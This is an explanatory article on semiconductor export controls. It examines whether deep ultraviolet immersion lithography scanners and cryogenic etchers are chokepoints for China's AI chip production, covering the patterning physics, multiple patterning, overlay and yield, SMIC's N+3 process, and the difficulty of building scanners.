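# Why deep ultraviolet immersion lithography and cryogenic etch tools are treated as chokepoints in advanced chip fabrication

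## How chips are made and what makes a machine a chokepoint

Chip factories use deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The scanners shine ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) through a thin layer of water onto the wafer. Cryogenic etchers cut patterns into the material, chilling the wafer far below 0 °C so that they can make very deep, narrow holes. Few companies make either machine, and none of the leading ones is Chinese. Some US lawmakers therefore see both as a way to limit how many advanced chips China can build, especially chips for artificial intelligence (AI).

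The Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner applied the word "chokepoint" to both immersion lithography and cryogenic etch machines in a press release of 2 April 2026, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. The first version of the bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (MATCH Act), would have barred sales of either machine to anyone in China. By early December 2026 Congress was weeks away from deciding whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Whether each machine is a chokepoint depends on what it does inside a factory and who else could supply it, so the answer may differ between the two.

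### The fabrication cycle

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon, usually 300 mm across. In a fabrication plant, or fab, robots carry the wafer from machine to machine. According to *How microchips are made*, by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for scanners, the process involves hundreds of steps, up to 100 layers of circuitry, and as much as four months from design to mass production. Most layers go through the same loop, which *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes for lay readers.

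A deposition machine lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material over the wafer. Another machine spreads a light-sensitive coating, the resist, on top. The wafer then enters the scanner, which shines light through a reticle, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer. Lenses shrink the image and project it onto the resist. With the most common kind of resist, the light makes the exposed areas soluble. A developer liquid washes those areas away and leaves the rest as a stencil.

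The scanner's light changes only the resist. The etcher then removes the film wherever the resist stencil leaves it bare. Wet etching does this in chemical baths. Advanced chips rely mostly on dry etching, which uses reactive gases, usually in the form of a plasma (a gas of charged particles). The scanner therefore determines where a feature goes and roughly how wide it is, while the etcher determines how deep it goes and how straight its walls are.

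On some layers, another machine fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Stripping and cleaning tools remove the leftover resist, polishing tools flatten the surface, and measuring tools check for defects and for overlay, which is how accurately the new layer lines up with the ones below. The cycle then repeats with the next film. After the last layer, a saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, or dies, ready for packaging.

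Small errors compound over so many steps. Suppose making a chip takes 500 steps and each step ruins one chip in a thousand. The yield, or share of chips that work, is then 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent. If each step ruins only one in ten thousand, the yield is 95 per cent. A fab therefore has good reason to be cautious about replacing machines, because a replacement that is slightly worse at a step repeated on dozens of layers can wipe out the profit on the whole wafer.

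### Which chips AI needs

Logic chips do the calculating. DRAM is fast working memory that stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor and loses its data when the power goes off. 3D NAND, the storage memory used in solid-state drives, keeps its data without power. Its makers stack the memory cells in layers and cut holes down through the stack. Li put the tallest designs at 175 layers in 2023, and they have since grown well beyond that. As the stacks grew, the holes became deep enough to need a specialized etcher.

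High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies connected by vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs). The stack sits beside the processor so that a lot of data can move between the two at once. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements.

An AI accelerator, the processor that trains and runs AI models, joins logic dies and HBM stacks in one package. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) therefore count three bottlenecks for China's AI chips: logic, memory and packaging. They rank logic as the most consequential and the hardest to replicate. A data centre also needs ordinary DRAM for its servers and 3D NAND for the drives that hold training data and saved models. The accelerator itself contains no 3D NAND, so a NAND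 shortage alone would not stop anyone from making accelerators.

Immersion scanners print layers of logic chips and DRAM, while cryogenic etchers work mainly on memory, especially NAND. The most advanced fabs still need immersion scanners even though they own newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which print with 13.5 nm light. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* describes how these fabs use EUV only for the most critical layers and print others with immersion and older machines.

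### Why "7 nm" is not a measurement

Debates about chip controls rely heavily on node names, the labels chipmakers give to successive generations of their processes. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) states that most AI chips are made using versions of a "five-nanometer" process from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. The number in that name does not refer to the size of any part of the chip.

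Down to about 500 nm, according to SemiWiki, the node name matched the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off. Gates then shrank faster than the names, and later more slowly, and in recent transistor designs the gate is longer than the name suggests. EDACafe (2020) quotes the engineers behind an industry roadmap as saying that each new name became simply 70 per cent of the last. Shrinking both sides of a square to 0.7 of their length roughly halves its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many transistors fit in the same space. Starting from 10, the rule gives 7, then 4.9, then 3.4, which the industry sells as 7, 5 and 3. But chipmakers kept introducing smaller names whether or not the dimensions shrank. TechInsights' *Nanometer Nonsense* complains that Samsung's "4 nm" process, 4LPX, has the same dimensions as its "5 nm" process, 5LPE.

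Pitch describes a chip's dimensions more accurately than the node name does. It is the distance from one line to the next in a repeated pattern, and half of it, the half-pitch, is roughly the width of one line. An engineer cited in *The Node Is Nonsense* says that multiplying the pitch of the gates by the pitch of the finest metal wires gives a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy. The scanner also controls pitch. An immersion scanner can print a pitch of about 80 nm in a single exposure, and chipmakers named that pitch "22 nm" by what Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, calls an unspoken agreement.

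A chip's node name does not identify the machine used to make it. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was selling "7 nm" chips in 2022 without any EUV machine, as Fedasiuk and Torres recount. A single exposure on its scanners cannot draw lines much finer than 40 nm, so SMIC built up its densest layers from several exposures, a technique called multiple patterning.

### Five tests for a chokepoint

Chokepoints were straits and canals before they were machines. Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, extends the term to any concentrated point of dependency through which a wider system must move, and warns that it becomes useless if every constraint qualifies. For chips, Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, used a tighter version: inputs that advanced production needs and that, for now, only the United States and its allies supply. The MATCH Act has a legal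 definition of its own. For judging a particular machine, the idea comes apart into five conditions:

1. Advanced production needs the tool.
2. Few firms sell it.
3. Substitutes are poor.
4. New makers take years to enter.
5. The states where the suppliers sit can act together.

A fab needs nearly every machine in it, so being necessary is not enough to make a machine a chokepoint. Polishing tools, for example, flatten a wafer dozens of times, and no advanced chip is made without them. The American firm Applied Materials still leads the market for these tools, but a Chinese newcomer, Hwatsing, entered it quickly. China's share of sales rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023, nearly all of it from Hwatsing, according to market data published in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

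Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts HBM at 4,174 and leading-edge (EUV) lithography at 10,000. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* gives ASML 91 per cent of the market for immersion scanners and the Japanese firm Nikon 9 per cent, using data from about 2021. Those shares give an index of roughly 8,400.

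A high score does not always mean that a machine is a chokepoint. Japan held 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers in Lin's data, but the machines are fairly simple and five other economies, including China, already made some. Defining a market too broadly can also mislead. Mertens, in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability*, points out that one of a firm's products may be a potent chokepoint while others are easy to replace. So the figures for etching tools in general are weak evidence about cryogenic etchers, and a machine is not irreplaceable just because ASML makes it.

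The difficulty of substituting for a supplier or entering its market is mostly a matter of time. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in *Technological Chokepoints*, a framework from the Tony Blair Institute, consider switching costs and time to replace alongside concentration. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds inventories and qualification periods, during which a customer tests whether a new supplier's product is good enough. If a rival is five years away, the supplier has about five years of leverage, or less if the buyer has stockpiled. During that time, the buyer risks losing output. Akimitsu notes that an upstream input is usually such a small part of the final cost that a higher price hardly matters, whereas losing the input stops production.

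The condition about supplier states is political and may be the weakest of the five. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an informal agreement on lithography exports in January 2023, but the rules that followed differ. American toolmakers may not service machines in China's advanced fabs, while Dutch and Japanese toolmakers still may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. On 25 November 2026, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to keep the MATCH Act from passing (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The dependence is mutual, since ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China.

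### A tool that passes and one that fails

EUV scanners meet the criteria for a chokepoint. All of the most advanced AI chips contain parts made with them, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). ASML is the only supplier. China's own version was still a prototype in August 2026 and had made no chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The Dutch government alone controls exports of ASML's scanners, and it has blocked exports to China since 2019. However, immersion scanners with multiple patterning can do part of the same work. Industry insiders put the yield at about 40 per cent, against the usual 80, Hindustan Times reports. Because they can partly replace EUV scanners, these older machines became the next target of export controls.

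Dry stripping tools, which clear leftover resist off the wafer, are not a chokepoint, because a ban on foreign ones would do little more than inconvenience China. Fabs need these tools as part of the patterning loop, but Chinese-owned firms held 35 per cent of the market in 2024, tied with Japan for the largest share, according to CSET's data. Much of that share belongs to Mattson, a US-based company that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016, so it partly reflects an acquisition rather than domestic skill. Even so, the Chinese toolmaker NAURA entered the market in 2024 and took 7 per cent of it within the year.

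The two machines in the MATCH Act lie somewhere between these cases, and probably not at the same point. An early CSET brief, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, called lithography the primary chokepoint in China's AI chip supply and etching a secondary one. Later sales figures fit that ranking. In 2024 Dutch and Japanese firms held 96 per cent of the lithography market, and Chinese firms' share had barely grown in five years. Chinese firms' share of the dry etching market had risen nine points since 2019, to 11 per cent. CSET cautions that market shares lag behind technical progress. They also cover whole classes of tool, so they can't show whether cryogenic etchers are a chokepoint. China planned to build about five immersion scanners in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, Tom's Hardware reported, but it had been importing around 90 a year, according to an estimate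 in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*.

Within weeks of the bill's introduction, lawmakers amended it to drop the blanket ban on cryogenic etchers, leaving immersion scanners as the only machines banned countrywide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

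## How immersion lithography prints features far smaller than its wavelength

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a phone processor that SMIC makes with immersion scanners. They found that its finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, about a sixth of the wavelength of the light that prints them. The optics achieve part of this reduction. Fabs get the rest by combining several exposures, or by using deposition and etching to multiply the lines that one exposure draws.

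### The resolution limit

A reticle covered with fine parallel lines acts as a diffraction grating. It splits the light passing through it into a straight-through beam and others that spread out on either side, at wider angles when the lines are finer. The lens must collect at least two of these beams and bring them together on the wafer, where they interfere to form bright and dark stripes. If the lines are so fine that only one beam enters the lens, the wafer is lit evenly and no pattern forms.

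How wide a fan the lens can handle depends on its numerical aperture (NA):

NA = n × sin θ

Here θ is the largest angle from the vertical at which light from the lens reaches the wafer. The refractive index, n, measures how much the medium between lens and wafer slows light. It is 1 for air and about 1.44 for water at this wavelength.

For a pattern with pitch p on the wafer and light of wavelength λ, neighbouring beams differ by λ/p in their value of n × sin θ. The lens accepts values from −NA to +NA, a range of 2 × NA. If the light strikes the reticle at a slant, the straight-through beam can enter at one edge of the lens and its neighbour at the opposite edge. Both fit as long as λ/p is no more than 2 × NA, so the smallest printable pitch is λ/(2 × NA) and the smallest half-pitch is λ/(4 × NA). Engineers write the general rule as:

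half-pitch = k1 × λ / NA

The factor k1 stands for everything apart from the wavelength and the lens, such as the angle of the light, the design of the reticle and the quality of the resist. The slanted-light calculation gives 0.25 as the lowest possible k1 for a single exposure. If the light falls straight onto the reticle, the minimum is 0.5.

The best dry 193 nm scanners have an NA of 0.93, so their resolution limit is 0.25 × 193 / 0.93, or about 52 nm. Immersion scanners have an NA of 1.35 and a limit of about 36 nm. Fabs work above the limit because the slightest error in focus or dose would ruin an image printed at it. Kattouw, Jacobs and Heil gave the practical resolution of an early ASML immersion scanner, the XT:1900Gi, as 40 nm, which corresponds to a k1 of 0.28. Slanted light sharpens lines that run in one direction but blurs those that run across them, so a layer near the limit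 has to consist of straight parallel lines.

### What the water does

The maximum angle at which light reaches the wafer is almost the same for both lenses, about 68 degrees for the dry lens and 70 for the immersion lens. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from the water's higher refractive index, n. In water, the wavelength shrinks from 193 nm to about 134 nm, and the finest printable pattern shrinks with it.

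Light that meets the boundary between glass and air at too large an angle from the perpendicular reflects back into the glass. Water lets more of that light out because its refractive index is closer to that of glass. SPIE, the optics society, explains in a field guide that the water lets light at larger angles reach the resist only if the lens is designed to supply it. Scanner makers therefore had to build new lenses to get the finer resolution. The University of Texas at Austin's *Immersion Lithography Theory* points out that water improves focus even with an old lens. For the same pattern, light travels at a smaller angle through water than through air, so the image stays sharp over a greater depth.

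Water is also very clear at 193 nm. *Water immersion optical lithography at 193 nm* (2004) reported absorption below 0.05 per centimetre, so a layer a millimetre thick absorbs only about 1 per cent of the light.

By 2005, industry groups were studying fluids with a higher refractive index than water as the next step. Light passes through the last piece of the lens, the fluid and the resist, and the NA cannot exceed the lowest refractive index among them. Water has the lowest index of the three, but with a higher-index fluid the limit would become the fused silica lens, which has an index of about 1.55. Even an NA of 1.55 would have lowered the theoretical half-pitch only from 36 nm to 31 nm. Simulations suggested that a workable 32 nm process needed an NA of at least 1.65, which meant inventing a new lens material as well as a new fluid. Double patterning could reach 32 nm with the lenses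 and water that fabs already had.

### Drawing more lines than one exposure can

TSMC's 7 nm process has wires with a pitch of 40 nm, half the smallest pitch a single immersion exposure can print. The most direct way to make them is litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). Designers divide the pattern between two reticles, each carrying every second line at a pitch of 80 nm. The scanner exposes the first reticle, and an etcher transfers its lines into a hard mask, a tough film that withstands the later steps. The fab strips the resist, applies a fresh coat and exposes the second reticle so that its lines fall midway between the first set. A second etch adds these lines to the hard mask, and a final etch transfers the combined pattern into the film below.

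A third round would in principle bring the pitch down to 27 nm, and a fourth to 20 nm. According to SemiWiki, chipmakers no longer favour adding rounds to go below half the original pitch, because they have a cheaper method.

That cheaper way is self-aligned double patterning (SADP), which needs only one exposure to draw the lines. The scanner prints temporary ridges, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm, and the fab trims them to 20 nm wide. A deposition machine then covers the wafer with an even film 20 nm thick. An etcher that cuts straight down removes this film from the tops of the mandrels and the floor between them but leaves it on their sides. Another etch removes the mandrels, leaving two thin walls, called spacers, on either side of where each mandrel stood. The spacers have a pitch of 40 nm, and a last etch transfers their pattern into the layer below.

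The two spacers can't be misaligned with each other the way two exposures can, because they formed on the same mandrel. But an error in the mandrel's width shifts the spacers' positions. If the mandrels come out 22 nm wide, the gaps between spacers alternate between 22 nm and 18 nm, a fault called pitch walking.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the spacer process, using the first spacers as mandrels for a second film, so each original mandrel produces four lines. SMIC appears to make the fins of its newest transistors this way. Ahmad and Wagner inferred that it prints mandrels every 128 nm to produce lines every 32 nm.

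The table compares the simplest version of each method. It leaves out the extra exposures for cutting the lines.

| Method | Exposures | Spacer films | Etch steps | Pitch from an 80 nm exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80 nm |
| LELE | 2 | 0 | 3 | 40 nm |
| SADP | 1 | 1 | 4 | 40 nm |
| SAQP | 1 | 2 | 7 | 20 nm |

With SAQP, deposition and etching machines do most of the shrinking, so the scanner's task is fairly easy. To make wires at a 40 nm pitch, it only has to print mandrels at a 160 nm pitch. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, written in early 2023, calculated that a dry 193 nm scanner could do this at a comfortable k1 of 0.385, though less economically than an immersion machine. It argued that controls meant to stop 7 nm production would have to cover dry scanners too. TSMC's 5 nm process has a 28 nm pitch, which requires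 mandrels at a 112 nm pitch. An immersion scanner can print these at a k1 of 0.39, but a dry one would need 0.27, which is close to the minimum. For printing lines alone, immersion is therefore useful but not required at 7 nm, and it becomes nearly necessary at 5 nm.

### Cutting the lines

Spacers form on every side of a mandrel, including its ends, so SADP and SAQP produce long, narrow loops. A circuit needs separate wires of different lengths, so the fab has to add exposures with cut masks, which remove pieces of line, or block masks, which stop the etcher from making a line in certain places.

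At a pitch of 40 nm, immersion light can resolve only lines, according to SemiWiki, so breaks in the lines must be exposed separately. Breaks too close together cannot share a mask. The lithography blogger chentfred, in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, counts one mask for the mandrels and up to four for cuts and blocks, or up to five exposures for a single SAQP layer. A forum analysis on SemiWiki counts four exposures, but only if the fab can etch one set of lines without damaging the lines next to them.

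This selective etching matters because a cut has little room for error. If lines and gaps are both 16 nm wide, a pitch of 32 nm, the opening in the cut mask must cover the full width of one line without touching either neighbour. Each edge of the opening must therefore land within a 16 nm gap, a margin of 8 nm either way. If the fab makes alternate lines from different materials and uses a chemical that attacks only one of them, the opening can overlap the neighbours without damaging them, and the margin grows to 24 nm. This requires more films and etches, and separate masks for the two sets of lines.

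Multiple patterning restricts chip designers as well as manufacturers, because some edges in an SADP layout are more prone to error than others. *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) distinguishes edges defined by a spacer from edges defined by a later trim mask. If the trim mask shifts sideways, the spacer-defined edges stay in place, but the trim-defined edges move and change the width of the wire. The paper proposes arranging circuit blocks so that a mandrel sits beside each vulnerable edge, which sometimes means flipping a whole block.

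### How errors use up the tolerance

Overlay error limits how many exposures a fab can split a layer into. For the 7 nm generation, AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* gave an overlay requirement of 3.5 nm on the finished product, with 2.5 nm of that allowed for the scanner. The rest allows for other sources of error, such as wafers that warp during processing.

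Suppose a fab uses LELE to make 20 nm lines with 20 nm gaps. If the second set of lines lands 3.5 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 16.5 nm and 23.5 nm. If all the lines are also 2 nm too wide, the narrower gap shrinks to 14.5 nm, over a quarter less than intended. At a pitch of 30 nm, the same errors would shrink the narrower gap by over a third. Wires that are too close can short-circuit, and uneven gaps slow some signals more than others.

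Adding exposures makes this worse because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. When two exposures each align to the same earlier layer with an error of 2.5 nm, the error between them is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 nm. If a fab instead aligns each exposure to the one before, the fourth can be misaligned with the first by about 4.3 nm. Overlay error also reduces the margin for cuts. In the example with a margin of 8 nm, errors of 3.5 nm in overlay, 2 nm in the edge of the cut and 1.5 nm in the position of the line would leave only 1 nm.

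Fabs that own EUV machines also need accurate overlay, because they still have to line up immersion layers with EUV layers. ASML designed its NXT:2000i immersion scanner to match its EUV machines to within 2.5 nm on the finished product, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML Announces Holistic Lithography Product Suite for The 7/5 Nanometer Node*. By 2022, ASML's newest immersion scanner had an overlay of 1.5 nm. A scanner with the right lens but poor overlay could print the mandrels for a 7 nm chip and still not place the cuts accurately, which is one reason export rules cover overlay as well as resolution.

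Extra passes also create more chances for defects. According to a published comparison cited in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, a 7 nm process without EUV needs roughly 19 masks for spacer-based patterning, from the transistors through the second metal layer, against about 10 for a comparable process with EUV. If each mask and its related steps ruined 2 per cent of the chips, 68 per cent would still work after 19 masks and 82 per cent after 10. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, but a higher loss per mask would widen the gap.

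Defects reduce the yield of large chips most, because each one has more area for a defect to land on. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. Tom's Hardware reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that D is about 0.14 for SMIC's 7 nm process, around double TSMC's figure for its N5 and N6 processes. At that density, a phone processor of 1.4 square centimetres would have a yield of 82 per cent, against 91 per cent at half the density. For an AI die of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that a scanner can expose at once, the figures would be 33 and 57 per cent. A process that is good enough for phones may therefore be poor for AI accelerators.

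### Immersion compared with EUV

Standard EUV machines use mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses and water, so their NA is only 0.33. They still print finer features than immersion machines because their light has a wavelength of just 13.5 nm. ASML gives their resolution as 13 nm, and that of its newer High-NA machines, which have an NA of 0.55, as 8 nm.

EUV is helpful but not essential at 7 nm. Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, warned that some 7 nm layers would take as many as 13 passes through an immersion scanner, according to eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*. TSMC and Intel nevertheless both made 7 nm products without EUV. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* describes immersion as perfectly capable of the job, but with longer production times and probably lower yields. With immersion, a metal layer at 40 nm pitch takes one exposure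 for the mandrels and at least one for the cuts. EUV doesn't always reduce that to a single exposure. SemiWiki calculates that an EUV image at this pitch is too blurred to form clean breaks, so its comparison assumes a separate cut for EUV too.

The difference is greater for 5 nm-class layers. In 2017 the Belgian research centre imec studied a metal layer with a pitch of 32 nm. Patterning it with immersion alone took SAQP and then three block masks, four exposures in all, which imec (2017) called "cost-prohibitive". Replacing the three block exposures with one EUV exposure cut the wafer cost by 20 per cent. A single EUV exposure for the whole layer saved more but was harder to get right. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026) describes later work on metal layers with pitches of 28 to 36 nm, each patterned in one exposure on a standard EUV machine.

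A group in Shanghai published a plan in 2023 for making 5 nm chips without EUV, with a metal pitch of about 30 nm. The plan called for up to six masks on some layers, and the group's main concerns were controlling line width and overlay. Chen estimated in *CSTIC 2023* that the multiple patterning alone would take about 80 masks.

Sources disagree on whether EUV is cheaper. SemiWiki's 2023 analysis found that an immersion LELE layer costs much less than a single EUV exposure and uses half as much energy, and that even four rounds of immersion patterning cost less than two of EUV. This is plausible for some layers because EUV scanners are expensive to buy and run. But a comparison of patterning costs leaves out chips lost to defects and the extra weeks a wafer spends in the fab. The comparison also depends on how many cuts a layer needs, and imec found EUV cheaper for a complete 32 nm layer,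 cuts included. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July 2026 that memory makers were replacing multiple patterning with "more cost-effective single-exposure EUV". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his customers already own immersion scanners and would have little reason to switch if EUV cost them more.

EUV eventually needs multiple exposures too. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that patterning one metal layer of Intel's planned 14A process with standard EUV machines would take three exposures and more than 40 process steps. Intel hopes to replace these with a single High-NA EUV exposure.

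### Where the method stops being practical

An immersion scanner can in theory reach a pitch of 19 nm with self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), according to chentfred. In a patent application first filed in October 2024, SMIC aimed for a 24 nm pitch in some zones of a chip and used looser litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE) patterns in others, because SAQP alone restricts the layout too much. The application doesn't show that SMIC can make the design in volume.

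The best evidence on what SMIC can make comes from its N+3 process, used for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner found that it packs 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses EUV on several layers. To reach that density, SMIC had to make its lowest metal layer at a pitch of 32.5 nm, which requires SAQP, while the tightest metal layers of N6 are at about 40 nm and need only double patterning. The wires in SMIC's layer alternate between 21.5 nm and 24 nm in width, which small errors in the spacers would be expected to cause. The trenches that hold these wires also narrow more towards the bottom than those in the layers above.

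SMIC has not reached 5 nm density. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) concluded that SMIC's N+3 process is significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted by 3DTested, expected "significant yield challenges" because of the tight metal pitch. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged N+3 unviable for data-centre AI chips because their larger size would lower yields.

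Opinions differ on how much further SMIC can go. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible next process, N+4, that would match the density of TSMC's N5 at 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre. The second metal layer would have to shrink from 40 nm to about 35 nm, which would require quadruple rather than double patterning, and the layer below it would probably have to follow. They consider each change plausible by itself but expect the combination to be slower, costlier and less tolerant of error than the step to N+3. Beyond that, they expect SMIC to need power wiring on the back of the wafer, or Huawei's plan to stack layers of logic.

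These views can be reconciled, because nobody has shown that N+4 is physically impossible or that it would make commercial sense. The practical limit appears to be a pitch of about 30 nm, where one layer can need five or six masks and the margins for error are only a few nanometres. But imec's "cost-prohibitive" judgement applied to companies that could buy EUV machines instead. SMIC can't, and SemiAnalysis argued in 2023 that a state willing to subsidize a 5 nm process without EUV could afford the extra cost.

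Even a fab with ample money still needs scanner time. A layer that passes through the scanner five times takes about five times as many machine hours as a layer printed once. Without EUV, a fab that wants denser chips therefore needs more immersion scanners to produce the same number of wafers, and low yields mean it needs more wafers to produce the same number of working chips.

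## Why an immersion scanner is hard to copy, and who can build one

Outside China, only ASML and Nikon make immersion scanners, and ASML sells nearly all of them. Chinese engineers have worked on lithography machines with state money since 2002. In July 2026, news outlets reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun building immersion scanners. A fab needs to know how accurately such a machine prints at full speed, because most of the difficulty is in combining accuracy with speed.

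### What each part has to do

ASML's fastest immersion scanners expose about 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware, or one every 11 seconds. Each exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, so a 300 mm wafer needs more than 80 of them, and each gets about 0.13 seconds. In that time the wafer slides beneath a narrow strip of light, slows down and reverses for the next exposure. It must average at least a quarter of a metre per second, and it moves faster than that while the light is on. The reticle moves the opposite way at four times the speed, because the lens shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size. The scanner's whole overlay allowance for a 7 nm chip is 2.5 nm, which a wafer moving at half a metre per second covers in five billionths of a second.

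The light comes from an excimer laser, in which an electric discharge makes argon and fluorine atoms pair up briefly. The pairs emit light at 193 nm as they break apart. Without further optics, the laser's wavelengths would span hundreds of picometres (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre), which would blur the image because the lens bends each wavelength by a slightly different amount. Optics inside the laser narrow this band to less than one picometre, or about five millionths of the wavelength. The laser also has to fire thousands of pulses a second with nearly equal energy, because a run of weak pulses makes lines the wrong width.

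Two companies, Cymer and Gigaphoton, dominate the supply of these lasers. Cymer is an American firm that ASML bought in 2013, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Gigaphoton is a Japanese firm founded by Komatsu and Ushio. Both laser makers have supplied Nikon as well as ASML, so a scanner maker in an allied country can buy a laser instead of developing one.

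The projection lens is harder to obtain. It is a column of many glass elements, plus mirrors in the immersion version, and their errors add up. Suppose the light waves must leave the lens in step to within 2 nm, about a hundredth of a wavelength, and the lens has 40 polished surfaces. If the errors are random, each surface can contribute only 2/√40, or about 0.3 nm. A bump on the glass delays the light by a little over half the bump's height, so each surface has to be accurate to about 0.6 nm, the width of a few atoms. The glass also absorbs some of the laser light and warms up, so the scanner has to keep adjusting the lens as it works.

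ASML gets all its lenses, mirrors and illuminators from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, according to a commentary on ASML's annual report at longform.social. Zeiss SMT works exclusively with ASML, which owns 24.9 per cent of it. Nikon makes its own lenses. In China, *New 0.75 NA ArF scanning lithographic tool* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2011) described a dry scanner with a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.75. In theory, such a lens can print a half-pitch of about 64 nm at best, compared with 36 nm for an immersion lens. Many of China's parts suppliers grew out of state-backed research institutes, such as the Changchun Institute of Optics, and have little experience of selling to chip factories.

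ASML's scanners have two wafer stages, the platforms that carry the wafers. While the lens exposes one wafer, sensors map the height and alignment marks of the next, so measuring doesn't take time away from exposing. The stages then swap places. They float to avoid friction, and sensors track their position to a fraction of a nanometre. When a stage reverses, it pushes on the rest of the machine, and the frame has to absorb that force before it shakes the lens. ASML and Nikon both design their own stages.

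The water caused the worst trouble in early immersion scanners. It has to fill the gap between the lens and the moving wafer, and the scanner has to suck it up before it escapes. Raaijmakers (2026), in *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, recalls that the first wafers from ASML's prototypes had more than 30,000 defects. The fast-moving stage was creating air bubbles that spoiled the image. One remedy was a curtain of carbon dioxide that steadies the water. Carbon dioxide dissolves in water far more easily than air does, so any bubbles of it soon shrink.

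At high speed, the wafer also drags droplets out from under the lens, and they cool the silicon as they evaporate. Cooling a 300 mm wafer by a thousandth of a degree makes it contract by about 0.8 nm if nothing holds it in place, so a few thousandths of a degree would use up the overlay allowance. The refractive index of the water under the lens also changes with temperature, by about 0.0001 per degree, which changes the optical path through a millimetre of water by about 100 nm. To keep that change to 1 nm, the scanner has to hold the water temperature steady to within a hundredth of a degree.

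Alignment sensors have to find marks from earlier layers on the wafer, even when polishing has worn them down and later films have covered them. Processing also warps the wafer, so the scanner has to measure many points, rather than the few a rigid wafer would need, and adjust the image to fit. Nikon's current immersion scanner has a separate alignment station that measures this distortion without slowing the exposures, according to the company's brochure *ArF Immersion Scanner*. Control software combines the measurements with a prediction of how the lens will heat up, and corrects the stages and lens during the scan. Each scanner maker writes this software for its own hardware, so a newcomer can't buy it separately.

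### Why the parts are harder to combine than to buy

Improving one part of a scanner often makes another perform worse. A faster stage exposes more wafers, but it also shakes the lens harder and leaves more droplets behind. Raaijmakers points out that Chinese sources almost always report precision and never seem to report throughput. A prototype could print good 28 nm patterns at a handful of wafers an hour and still be useless to a fab. He estimates that a commercially viable machine needs to process about 100 wafers an hour.

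Engineers discover many faults only by running huge numbers of wafers. If a fault spoils one wafer in 100,000, an ASML scanner exposing 300 wafers an hour around the clock would encounter it about every two weeks. Five trial machines, each exposing five wafers an hour, would take more than five months to encounter it once. ASML has thousands of scanners in customers' fabs, so it learns about rare faults quickly and can compare how the same fault appears on different machines.

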